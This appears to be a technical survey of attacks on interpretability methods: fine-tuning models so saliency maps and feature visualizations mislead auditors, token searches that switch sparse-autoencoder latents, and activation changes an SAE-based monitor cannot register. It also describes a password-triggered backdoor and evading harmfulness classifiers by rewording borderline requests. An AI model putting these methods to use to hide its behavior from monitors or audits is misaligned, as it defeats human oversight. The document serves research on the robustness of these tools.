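A model's owner can hide something by retraining the model until its explanations look harmless. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and fine-tunes the classifier so that its saliency map shows little importance for either, at essentially the same accuracy. A regulator who has only the final model has no earlier map to compare with the new one.

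The fine-tuning minimizes the usual classification error plus λ times a penalty on the explanation. One penalty makes the maps highlight the edges of every picture. Another swaps the maps for two classes, so that in a picture with both an elephant and a fire truck, the explanation for "elephant" highlights the truck. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 2%, or 1% when a correct answer anywhere in the classifier's five best guesses counted. Altering a picture affects only that picture's map, but an altered model also gives misleading maps for pictures not used in the fine-tuning. Heo and colleagues also found that a model trained to fool one explanation method often fooled others. The methods they fooled included Grad-CAM, which had passed earlier sanity checks for saliency maps.

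*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such retraining can work. Natural pictures fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's answers on that surface determine how its score changes along the surface, but not how the score changes in directions leading away from it. The classifier's owner can therefore choose the slopes in those directions freely without changing the answer for any natural picture. Since a gradient map includes these slopes, the owner can choose much of the map.

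Feature visualizations are even further from natural pictures. They are synthetic images that show what a unit of the network (a neuron or a group of neurons that share weights) responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the unit's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this difference from photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a detector that tells photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the activation of, say, the unit for feathers when the input is a photograph, and that of the unit for donuts when it is synthetic. The output unit therefore responds to feathers in normal use, but visualizing it produces an image of a donut. With such a circuit on every unit of the last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.5%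 of the time.

They then manipulated the visualizations without the detector, by adding units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds its highest value on natural images. This works because visualizations usually drive a unit to much higher activations than any natural image does. In one layer of a ResNet-50, another common classifier, the added units made all 512 visualizations nearly identical and left accuracy unchanged.

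Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified network, InceptionV1. They compared its activations for a class's visualization with its activations for photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two were about as different as activations for photographs of unrelated classes. This difference, which the added circuits exploit, therefore exists in ordinary networks too.

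They then proved a limit on what any visualization of this kind can guarantee. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest activation, 1, and its lowest, 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Without strong further knowledge of the network, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error, because another unit could have the same two extremes but behave differently in between. This limit applies to the worst case, and the units in a trained network may be easier to predict. Still, it supports their advice to use visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and not to rely on them when auditing someone else's model.

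An auditor could find the added circuits by inspecting the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the weights. They assume that the attacker knows roughly where a visualization starts. Fine-tuning then makes the unit's activation rise smoothly along the route from there to a picture the attacker chooses, and peak at that picture. Each step of the visualization covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If the fraction is a tenth, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second training term keeps the activations on natural pictures close to their original values.

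An attack on a ResNet-50 made the visualization of the "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other pictures almost perfectly. The manipulated visualization shows the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole composition. In small networks trained on small pictures, the visualization matched the target almost exactly. Wider networks lost less accuracy to the attack. In a series of classifiers trained on the same small pictures, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points and the widest lost 2 to 5.

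Bareeva and colleagues also describe a hypothetical audit that uses an SAE. They built a weapon detector on CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, and deliberately trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. An auditor would split the activations into latents with an SAE, name each latent from its visualization and trace which ones affect the answer. After the attack, the visualization of the assault rifle direction showed a penguin, so the auditor would miss the flaw. In the actual experiment, they obtained the rifle direction by subtracting average activations, without using an SAE.

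Their defense is for the auditor to look at the photographs that activate the unit most, since the attack preserves the unit's response to natural pictures. For the rifle direction, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although the top photograph after the attack showed a Dalmatian. This check depends on the attacker leaving the natural responses alone. Both Geirhos and Bareeva cite work by Nanfack and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to change the top photographs as well.

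### Counterparts for sparse autoencoders

SAEs have only a partial counterpart to the concept examples. An SAE learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations, so there is no small set of striped pictures to corrupt. However, someone who could plant text in the corpus used to label the latents might change a latent's label without changing the latent, and scoring the label on the same corpus might not reveal the change. Text planted in the SAE's training data could in principle shift the dictionary, but it would have to outweigh a great deal of ordinary text.

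Retraining the model is an attack that carries over more fully to SAEs. A developer who knows which SAE an auditor will use could fine-tune the model with a penalty on that SAE's latents, much as Heo and colleagues did with saliency maps. The auditor could make this harder by training a new SAE after receiving the model, since the developer could not fit the model to that SAE in advance.

The closest counterpart to the attacks on saliency maps is altering the input, as in Li and colleagues' word swaps, although their search does not try to keep the model's output the same. The curvature bound does not apply to latents, because they depend on the activation itself, whereas a gradient map depends on the slope of the classifier's function. The first step of the argument does carry over, because an attacker who must keep the model's answer the same can still change its activations in many ways.

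## Searching for such inputs: token swaps and continuous changes

An attacker who controls only the input has to search for a text that moves the activation h far enough to switch a latent. The encoder's weights alone determine how far h must move, but finding a text that moves it that far is the hard part.

### How far the activation has to move

Write w_j for latent j's row of the encoder matrix, b_j for its bias and θ_j for its threshold, which is zero in a ReLU SAE. While the latent is off, its score falls short of the threshold by

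gap = θ_j − (w_j · h + b_j)

Changing the activation by Δh adds w_j · Δh to the score, so the latent switches on once

w_j · Δh > gap

For a given length of Δh, the dot product is largest when Δh points along w_j, and it then equals ‖w_j‖ ‖Δh‖. The smallest sufficient change therefore has a length of about gap / ‖w_j‖. If the gap is 0.5, the row has length 1 and the activation has length 100, a change of length of about 0.5 is enough, which is 0.5% of the activation's length. A change of the same length in the opposite direction turns off an active latent whose score is 0.5 above its threshold.

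Random noise is far less efficient. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change of length 0.5 typically moves the score by only 0.5/√4096, or about 0.008, and half the time in the wrong direction. To move the score by 0.5, noise would typically need a length of 32, or 32% of the activation's length. Someone who can choose Δh freely can also switch on many latents at once with a small change. If 30 latents have perpendicular rows and gaps of 0.5, the shortest change that switches them all on has length 0.5 × √30, or about 2.7.

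In a TopK SAE, latent j has to outscore one of the k currently active latents rather than pass a fixed threshold. It outscores latent m when (w_j − w_m) · Δh exceeds the current gap between their scores. If w_j and w_m are perpendicular and have length 1, their difference has length √2, so the smallest change that closes a gap of 0.5 has length of only about 0.35, because it raises j's score while lowering m's.

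### Why no text may produce that change

Someone with access to the model's internals can add any Δh, but a user can only choose text, which consists of whole tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 15-token prompt has about 1.5 million variants with one token replaced. These variants give at most 1.5 million values of Δh in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the short change along w_j may not be close to any of them.

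Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering, the practice of adding a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs, almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces exactly. Their proof treats the squared distance between the steered activation and the ordinary activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. That function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, the weights at which it is zero have probability zero. Since there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

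They also looked for matches in three small chat models by testing every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. This search recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first position.

But an attacker does not need to match a steered activation exactly to switch a latent. Any Δh that satisfies the inequality works, even a long one that points mostly in other directions. The changes that work fill the whole region on one side of a flat boundary, and the theorem rules out only individual points. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close an ordinary activation can come to a steered one. So an attacker who cannot produce the shortest Δh may still be able to switch the latent with a longer one.

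### Continuous search

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. A continuous search ignores the fact that only certain vectors belong to tokens and adjusts the embeddings directly, much as an attack on an image adjusts pixels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, write out the usual procedure, projected gradient steps. They use it to train models that forget less when they learn new tasks, but it would work equally well on a latent. If Δ is the change to the embeddings, ε is the limit on its length and L is the quantity to increase, each step computes

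Δ ← Π_ε(Δ + α ∇L / ‖∇L‖)

These are the steps of an image attack with step size α, except that the limit applies to the whole change. If Δ becomes longer than ε, Π_ε shortens it to length ε. Liu and colleagues use the model's error on its task as L, but an attacker would use the latent's score.

Liu and colleagues take K steps of size ε/K. Starting from zero, Δ can then reach the limit only if every step points in the same direction, so a stronger attack would use larger steps, or more steps of the same size. They also consider a single step and a random change of length ε. The random change is a useful baseline for attacks on latents too, because it shows whether a search does better than noise.

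With no limit on Δ, continuous inputs can in principle do almost anything. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers can produce any output vector from some real-valued input. The main idea fits in a few lines. Each part of such a network computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN (layer normalization) rescales x to a standard size. However large x is, f(LN(x)) therefore stays within some bound. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies

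x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so it has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. That point is the x we want.

The same argument applies to the layers below an SAE, so for any activation there is some set of embeddings that produces it. Those embeddings may be nowhere near real tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their result does not make the embeddings easy to find. The result also does not conflict with the theorem about steering, which concerns inputs made of tokens. Replacing each optimized embedding with the nearest real token often loses the continuous solution, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025).

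### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Token search avoids this problem by testing only real text. Li and colleagues adapt Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method developed to change a model's output. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) had already used it to search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron inside a model. Li and colleagues search for a replacement token at one position as follows.

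1. Compute the gradient of a smooth loss with respect to the embedding at that position. For each token in the vocabulary, take the dot product of the gradient with the difference between that token's embedding and the current one. This estimates how much the loss would change after the swap, and a single backward pass through the model covers the whole vocabulary.
2. Keep the m tokens with the best estimates.
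3. Draw B candidates at random from these tokens, put each into the text, run the model and the encoder, and measure the true metric.
4. If the best candidate beats the current text, continue from it. Repeat T times.

Like the overlap ratio, the on-or-off metric for a single latent has no useful gradient. For a latent t with score s_t, Li and colleagues therefore use the smooth quantity

log(exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j))

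which rises when the latent's score rises relative to the others. Choosing among candidates by whether the latent is on would also fail, since all the unsuccessful ones would tie. They choose by the latent's rank among all latents instead. In the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", replacing "bounce" with "estate" raised one latent from rank 9,715 to rank 9. In "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" with "mycelium" lowered another from rank 4 to rank 1,247.

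For single latents, m is 300, B is 100 and T is 10, so the search measures at most 1,000 candidates per position. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the search rejects more than 99% of them based on the gradient alone, which is reliable only near the current embedding.

### When the gradient ranks tokens wrongly

An invented case with two-dimensional embeddings shows how this can go wrong. With the rest of the text fixed, let the latent's score depend on the embedding (x, y) at one position as

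s(x, y) = x − x² + y²

The current token is at (0, 0), where the score is 0. The latent switches on when the score exceeds 0.5. The gradient is (1 − 2x, 2y), which equals (1, 0) at the current token, so the estimated score for each candidate is its x-coordinate.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

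The estimates rank the three tokens in the reverse of their true order, and only C switches the latent on. A search that measures the two top-ranked tokens at each step will measure A and B, then move to B. The gradient at B is (−0.2, −0.4), which gives an estimated change of 0.04 for returning to the original token, −0.16 for A and −0.36 for C. The search therefore measures the original token and A. Neither beats 0.28, so it stays at B and never tests C, however many steps it takes.

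A continuous search with ε = 1 can do better on the same function. The highest score within that distance is 1.125, at the points (0.25, 0.97) and (0.25, −0.97). If the search ends at the upper point, the nearest token is C, which activates the latent. If it ends at the lower point, the nearest token is B, which leaves the latent off.

### What a success or a failure shows

A successful token search produces a text that anyone can run again. This proves that such an input exists, regardless of the search method, but not whether the fault lies in the model or the SAE. A successful continuous search shows that the model and encoder together are sensitive near this input. That is a worst case, and the point it finds may not correspond to any text, as with the lower point in the example. The result is still relevant where an attacker can supply continuous inputs, such as images.

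A failed continuous search is only weak evidence that token swaps will fail, unless ε is large enough to include the tokens an attacker could use. In the example with ε = 0.5, the highest score is 0.375, so no continuous change within the limit switches the latent. Swapping in C does switch it, but C lies at distance 1, outside the limit. Even with a large enough ε, the search may have stopped too early, because gradient methods can also get stuck when searching continuous inputs.

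*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that token searches miss inputs that exist. The team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the password "flower", then searched for the password. GCG recovered it in only 2.5% of cases, and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), Thompson and colleagues' extension of GCG that also rewards natural-sounding text, in 5.1%. Neither method recovered a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole password is in place.

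These searches targeted the model's output, which may be harder than targeting a latent. Another model's wrong answers depended on signs that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find that trigger when it targeted the output, but when it targeted the direction of a linear probe trained to detect the trigger, it produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an attacker may not have. An SAE latent, however, already provides a direction to target, so the password figures probably overstate how often a search for a latent would fail.

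Searches for text that activates an internal target can give very different results from run to run. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model, from different random starting texts. The highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs, so a single run could have led to a serious underestimate of how strongly text can activate the neuron. One cause is that the search changes one token at a time. When a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may make the text worse even if replacing both would improve it.

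This makes it hard to interpret the one setting where Li and colleagues' attacks consistently failed, switching on the latents with the lowest scores for a given text. They suggest that most of these latents are dead, meaning that no input activates them. That is plausible, but an attack would also fail on a live latent if the search missed the inputs that activate it. Running the SAE over a large body of text would settle some cases, because a latent that fires even once is not dead.

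When only one token can change, trying every token in the vocabulary is a stronger test. For Llama 3 this means about 128,000 runs of the model per position, instead of at most 1,000. This takes a lot of compute, but Mishra and colleagues searched whole vocabularies in their small models. If the search fails, it proves that no single replacement at that position can switch the latent in that text.

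Searching takes little compute if the attacker can use only close synonyms. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) reports that, under a strict similarity limit, a word that has any permitted replacement has only about three, and picking one at random worked about as well as elaborate search. Searching takes much more compute when many words can change together, because ten words with three replacements each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions of the text.

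Comparing continuous and token search on the same latents would show how much of the worst case an attacker can reach with text. A search of preprints found no paper that makes this comparison, and Li and colleagues run only the token search. If a tiny change in the embeddings can alter a latent but no single-token swap can, that latent would be a poor choice for interpreting images or other continuous inputs, but it might be adequate against an attacker who can change only one token.

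## Single-token changes that switch language-model latents

Li and colleagues used the token search to measure how often a single-token change switches latents in three open language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B), and found that it did in most settings. It is harder to tell how much of the switching was an error, because a strange word alters the text, and some of the new latents may correctly represent the altered text.

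Li, Srinivas and colleagues posted the first version, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, in May 2025. They revised it and gave it its present title in January 2026, then published it that March at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The versions differ in their controls, some of their figures and their claims about the model.

### The experiment

The revision covers five SAEs. Two read Gemma 2 2B (with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents), two read Gemma 2 9B (16,000 and 131,000), and one reads Llama 3 8B (131,000). The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama one uses TopK. Each of four datasets supplies two kinds of text:

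| Dataset | Text the attacker alters | Text to imitate | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | Business headlines | Sports headlines | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | Positive film-review sentences | Negative film-review sentences | 10 to 20 |
| Art & Science | Sentences on art and the humanities | Sentences on science and technology | 20 to 30 |

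For each combination of SAE and dataset, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs whose latents overlapped by less than 30%, or 35% for Gemma 2 2B. Starting overlaps vary by SAE, so the pairs do too, and small differences between SAEs' results mean little. The results are averages over every position in the text plus one appended token.

They add the phrase "The previous sentence is about" to every text, so they read the latents where the model is about to name the topic. The main results therefore concern the model's summary of a sentence, and the latents at the altered word could behave differently.

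### What one token changed

When the search only had to disturb the latents, one token reduced the overlap with the original text's latents to roughly 20% to 30%. For example, appending "MyBatis", the name of a programming tool, to a request for a threatening letter reduced the overlap to 20.2%. When the search had to imitate an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text's latents. Over 60% of the individual latents that Li and colleagues selected could be manipulated, and about 90% when the aim was to suppress them.

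The first version gives a finer breakdown for two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, at layer 20 of Llama 3 8B and layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B. These are the average results of replacing one token:

| | Llama, Art & Science | Llama, AG News | Gemma, Art & Science | Gemma, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap left with the original text | 15.4% | 22.2% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| Relative rise in overlap with the unrelated text | 29.2% | 26.3% | 31.9% | 24.8% |
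| Success in switching on latents that the unrelated text activates | 59.2% | 57.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| Success in switching off latents that the unrelated text leaves off | 86.4% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 92.2% |
| Success in switching off the original text's most active latents | 34.3% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Success in switching on the original text's least active latents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers picked the latents. For the two higher rates, they picked latents whose state differed between the two texts, so they already knew that each one could switch. Suppression worked on 85% to 92% of these, but on only about 30% of the latents that were most active on the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of the most active latents fire on almost any input. If so, the low rate is not reassuring, because a latent that is always active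 can't be used to detect a particular concept. But if some of them represent the text's main concept, the most prominent latents are also the hardest to suppress. Counting how often each one fires on ordinary text would help to decide between these explanations.

Attempts to switch on the least active latents failed in both versions. Dead latents or a weak search could explain this. Another possible reason is that the latents with the lowest scores are by definition among the furthest below their thresholds, so they tend to need the largest change in h.

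In the first version, imitation raises the overlap by much less than a near doubling. For Gemma on Art & Science, the overlap rises from 30.1% to about 40%, a relative increase of 31.9%. In the revision, Li and colleagues report that a synonym swap leaves an overlap with the original about 15 points higher than the best overlap with the unrelated text, which works out at 51% to 58%.

Both versions allow 30 rounds with 200 candidates each, so a longer search does not explain the difference. The choice of pairs may explain a few percentage points. The average starting overlap in the first version was 31.3% on one dataset and 33.4% on the other, whereas the revision keeps mainly pairs below 30%. Pairs chosen for unusually low overlap will tend to rise after almost any edit. The claim is also that one token "can" nearly double the overlap, which may describe the stronger results rather than the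 average.

Appending a token worked better than replacing one when the aim was to imitate an unrelated text. On the headlines, appending one token raised the overlap with that text by 64.5% in Llama and 56.2% in Gemma, more than twice the rise from replacing one. This may be because the appended token comes right before the phrase where the researchers read the latents. The result is hard to see in the revision, where a token appended to a 15-token text contributes only one sixteenth of the average.

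The attacks worked at every depth that Li and colleagues tried, but deeper latents were easier to disrupt, and attempts to imitate an unrelated text ended further from their target. In Gemma, three-token suffixes raised the overlap with the unrelated text from 47.2% to 64.8% at layer 10 and from 15.7% to 39.1% at layer 40. One-token suffixes, chosen only to disturb the latents, left 21.7% of the original list at layer 10 and 6.3% at layer 40. Llama showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the trend to the language model and not to the SAEs. That may be right, but each layer has its own SAE, so comparing layers changes both at once.

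### How much any strange word would change

Neither version includes the natural control, which would be to put a random token in the same place and count how many latents change. The revision includes the synonym test, in which 66% to 73% of the most active latents remain, but a synonym is a much milder edit than "UITableView".

The transfer experiment comes closest to the missing control. In the first version, Li and colleagues took tokens chosen to disturb one model and put them into the same texts for the other model. Such a token is odd, but nobody chose it with the second model's latents in mind. Setting these results beside the synonym test gives the following overlaps with the original text:

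| Replacement | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | 68.7% | 66.2% |
| A token chosen to disturb the other model | 55.7% | 59.1% |
| A token chosen to disturb this model | 20.2% | 15.4% |

The comparison is rough because the synonym figures come from the revision and may rest on different texts, and because the two models split words into tokens differently. Still, a token chosen for the other model did only 13 points more damage than a synonym in Gemma and 7 points more in Llama. A token chosen for the model being tested did a further 36 to 44 points of damage. A random token would probably do less damage than a transferred one, because the transferred token was found by searching for disruptive words. So the presence of a strange word probably explains no more than about half of the drop.

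Imitation attacks that used a single replacement hardly transferred. Overlap with the unrelated text rose by 15.8% of its starting value in Gemma (about five points) and 18.9% in Llama (about six points). An attacker who has to practice on a substitute model can scramble the list somewhat but has little control over what it shows.

The changes a tailored token causes aren't all errors. Many of the winning tokens, like "UITableView", are names from computer code, so some of the new latents may be correct. In one attack in the first version, the search appended "UAV AMC algorithms" to a sentence about Islamic architecture to imitate a text about self-driving vehicles. UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, so latents for vehicles and algorithms should activate, and a higher overlap with the text about vehicles is partly accurate.

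Because the list has a fixed length, each correct new latent also pushes an old one off, even if the old concept is still in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a related effect in a simulation. Adding randomly chosen dictionary directions to an activation, always with a positive sign, made some previously active latents disappear. At some layers this happened about as often as with real changes to the text.

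But if the whole drop came from new latents that correctly represent the code fragment, 70% to 80% of the latents in the summary of a sentence about something else would have to be about that one fragment. That seems too many. The labels of the new latents would show how much of the drop this explains.

### Latents with known labels

A separate test on Gemma 2 9B avoids much of this difficulty. Li and colleagues took latents with consistent labels from Neuronpedia, found the sentences that activate each one most, and searched for a replacement elsewhere in the sentence that would stop the latent from activating. In this test they measured each latent's activation at the word that triggers it, without the added phrase.

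One latent, at layer 29, activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its strongest example is a sentence about a man who was stabbed "several times" and "managed to grab a radio which he hurled against a post". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", even though the clause containing "hurled" was unchanged. Another latent, at layer 35, activates on "was", "has" and "is". In a sentence about lard and cholesterol, it switched off at "was" when the search replaced an earlier "the" with a fragment of code.

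These are the clearest cases of suppression in the work, because the word that the label describes is still there but the latent no longer activates on it. The search also suppressed the first latent at "radio" and "post", but these examples are weaker because neither is the kind of word its label lists. The latent's inactivity there makes the label more accurate, if anything. The researchers describe the attacks as very successful in this setting but illustrate only two latents and give no success rate.

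### Whether the model changed as well

Both versions claim that the attacks leave the model itself more or less alone, but they mean different things by it.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs and datasets | Two SAEs, two datasets | Five SAEs, four datasets |
| Permitted edit | Replace one token or append up to three | Replace or append one token |
| Part of the model said to be largely unaffected | Its outputs | Its activations |
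| Main control | Another model compares its summaries | Linear probes on its activations |
| Baseline without an attack | None | Synonym swaps |
| Conclusion on monitoring | SAEs "may be ill-suited" | They "might be ill-suited" unless someone first denoises or postprocesses the latents |

To check whether attacks changed a text's main topic, Li and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "The previous sentence is about" before and after each attack, then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the completions had the same topic. They tested 100 successful attacks per kind of edit and took a majority vote over five completions for each attack. The topic stayed the same in 95% to 100% of cases after a one-token replacement and in 93% to 94% after a three-token suffix. GPT-4.1-mini's judgments matched the researchers' hand labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

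This is reasonable evidence that most attacks did not change how the model interpreted the sentence's topic, but there were exceptions. After a suffix that began "differential geometry", Gemma described a sentence about a civil rights statue as about "the differential geometry of curves and surfaces". In that case, the latents would have been wrong if they had not changed. The researchers used the same check to decide how many tokens the search could alter, so the high percentages partly reflect that choice.

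Sharing a topic is also a loose standard for counting two completions as the same. GPT-4.1-mini accepted a pair in which one completion said that the artist was a woman who paints and the other said that the artist was born in 1989. A stricter test would compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token. This would take little extra computation, because the researchers already read the latents at the position where the model predicts its next token. Neither version reports this comparison. The researchers also didn't test whether a model still answers the altered AdvBench requests as it would have answered the originals. An attacker who wants to hide a harmful request from a monitor and still get a reply would need the model to do so.

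The revision turns to the activations. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model and dataset to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a headline is about business. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on unaltered texts. They then ran it on 600 altered ones and counted how much more often it missed the concept:

| Extra misses, in percentage points | AdvBench | AG News | SST2 | Art & Science |
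|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

In all three models the loss was largest for positive sentiment in film reviews. One word can carry the sentiment of a short review, so some of those misses may be correct. Elsewhere the broad concept nearly always survived. On AdvBench in particular, the signal for "harmful" stayed readable in h while the latents changed. This does not show that probes withstand attack better than latents, because the search targeted only the latents.

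The conclusion that the attacks do not "notably" affect the activations goes beyond this evidence. If h has length 100 and an edit moves it by 60 at right angles to both h and the probe's direction, the probe's score stays the same even though h turns by about 31°. Neither version reports how far h moved after attacks or synonym swaps.

No selected latent switched after a synonym swap. The synonym test used the latents that were most and least active on the original text. In the first version, the search suppressed about 30% of the most active latents and switched on none of the least active, which is still a clear effect compared with synonym swaps. The 90% success rate for suppression is not comparable because it comes from latents that differ between two texts.

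### Later work with ordinary edits

Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication of these attacks and no published reply to them. Two teams have since measured, on a larger scale, how latents respond to harmless edits, and their results help to interpret the baseline.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. They trained their own TopK SAEs, including some for Gemma 2 9B. In the Gemma SAEs, a rare latent (one active on 0.5% to 5% of activations) that was active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase only 65% to 67% of the time. In a wide SAE for GPT-2, a small older model, the figure was 58.5% for rare latents and 95.6% for those active at least half the time. The latents closest to the TopK cutoff turned off in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%.

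These figures help explain how a synonym can replace a third of the list in the earlier experiment without switching any of the selected latents. The selected latents were the most and least active, so most were probably far from the cutoff, while the latents that changed were likely near it. A person who reads only the few strongest latents would therefore see less random change than the overlap ratio implies. An adversarial search can still switch some of the strongest latents, as the 30% success rate indicates.

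Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared six kinds of edit on 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs, including some for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two kinds were local edits, which added punctuation or swapped a word, such as "Maya" for "Olivia" in a sentence about concert tickets. The other four added text around the request, such as an unrelated sentence about an office window or the label "Prompt:". Mei and Ma measured the latents at the end of a phrase that appears in every version of the prompt.

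In all 27 SAEs, the additions shifted the latents more than the local edits did, and the averages imply a shift about three times as large. This measure covers at most twenty latents per prompt, those that moved most and mostly in the same direction, so it can't be converted into an overlap ratio. The result still suggests that a one-token limit is a poor guide to the changes a deployed dictionary has to withstand. Even without an attacker, users often add greetings, context and formatting, which may move the latents further than an ordinary word swap.

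Mei and Ma also trained linear classifiers on the latents to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then tested the unchanged classifiers on edited prompts. Some prompts that were classified correctly in their original form were misclassified in at least two of ten edited versions. These repeated failures were more likely when the classifier's margin on the original prompt was narrow. Ranking prompts by that margin alone separated the repeated failures from the rest with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.901 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone trying to evade such a classifier might therefore start with a borderline request and try a few ordinary rewordings, without needing the model's weights or gradients.

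## Changes in behavior that the latents do not show

In the word-swap attacks, the latents changed while the model's representation of the topic mostly stayed the same. A change in behavior without a change in the latents is worse for anyone who uses latents to monitor a model, because nothing prompts them to investigate. Linear algebra shows that many changes to the model's activations can leave an SAE's latents unchanged, but experiments are needed to determine whether those changes affect behavior and whether an attacker can produce them.

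### Activation changes that leave the code the same

A latent that is off switches on when w_j · Δh exceeds its gap. Turning this condition around gives the changes that an SAE cannot register at all. The code z is exactly the same after a change Δh if

w_j · Δh = 0 for every active latent j

w_j · Δh ≤ gap_j for every inactive latent j

The equations must hold exactly because an active latent's strength is its score, so any change to the score changes the code. An inactive latent's score can change without affecting the code as long as it stays below the latent's threshold. The same conditions apply under TopK, where the threshold is the lowest active score.

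Suppose that a model has the activation h = (2, 0, 0) and refuses a request when the third number is above 1. Two latents each have a threshold of 0.5. Latent A's score is the first number, so A is on with strength 2. Latent B's score is 0.6 times the second number plus 0.8 times the third, which gives 0, so B is off. Adding (0, 0, 1.5) to the activation makes the model refuse, but it also raises B's score to 1.2 and switches B on. Adding (0, −2, 1.5) also makes the model refuse, but B's score is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so the code stays the same. This hidden change has length 2.5 instead of 1.5 because it includes the −2 needed to keep B's score at 0.

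In Gemma 2 9B, h has 3,584 entries. With 100 active latents, there are 100 equations. Each equation removes at most one dimension, so the changes to h that satisfy all of them form a space of at least 3,484 dimensions.

The inactive latents limit how far h can move in these dimensions, though they do not remove any of them. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, nearly all are inactive, and a change in h stays hidden only if it pushes none of them past its threshold. Suppose every encoder row has length 1 and every gap is 0.5. A step along the row of an inactive latent then has to stay under about 0.5. A step of length r in a random direction typically changes a score by r/60, and the largest rise among 16,000 latents is about four times that. So h can move by 7 or 8 in a random direction before any latent switches on, which is 7% or 8% of an activation of length 100. Real gaps vary, and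 the latents nearest their thresholds set the limit. If the rows are spread evenly, a long enough step in any direction will switch some latent on.

A person who reads only which latents are active, and not how strongly, will miss more changes. The equations no longer apply, because an active latent can rise or fall as long as it stays above its threshold. This person therefore cannot detect a short step in any of the 3,584 directions.

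An attacker can reach much less than this. It is very unlikely that any one-token replacement would satisfy 100 exact equations, so an attacker working with text can realistically aim only for a code that changes too little for anyone to notice. The conditions must also hold separately at every token position and layer that the monitor covers. Images give an attacker more freedom, because a 224 by 224 color image has about 150,000 values to adjust, though only within ε. In either case, the change must affect the model's later layers to alter its behavior.

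### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction ĥ depends only on z. If z stays the same, so does ĥ, and the new reconstruction error is

(h + Δh) − ĥ = (h − ĥ) + Δh

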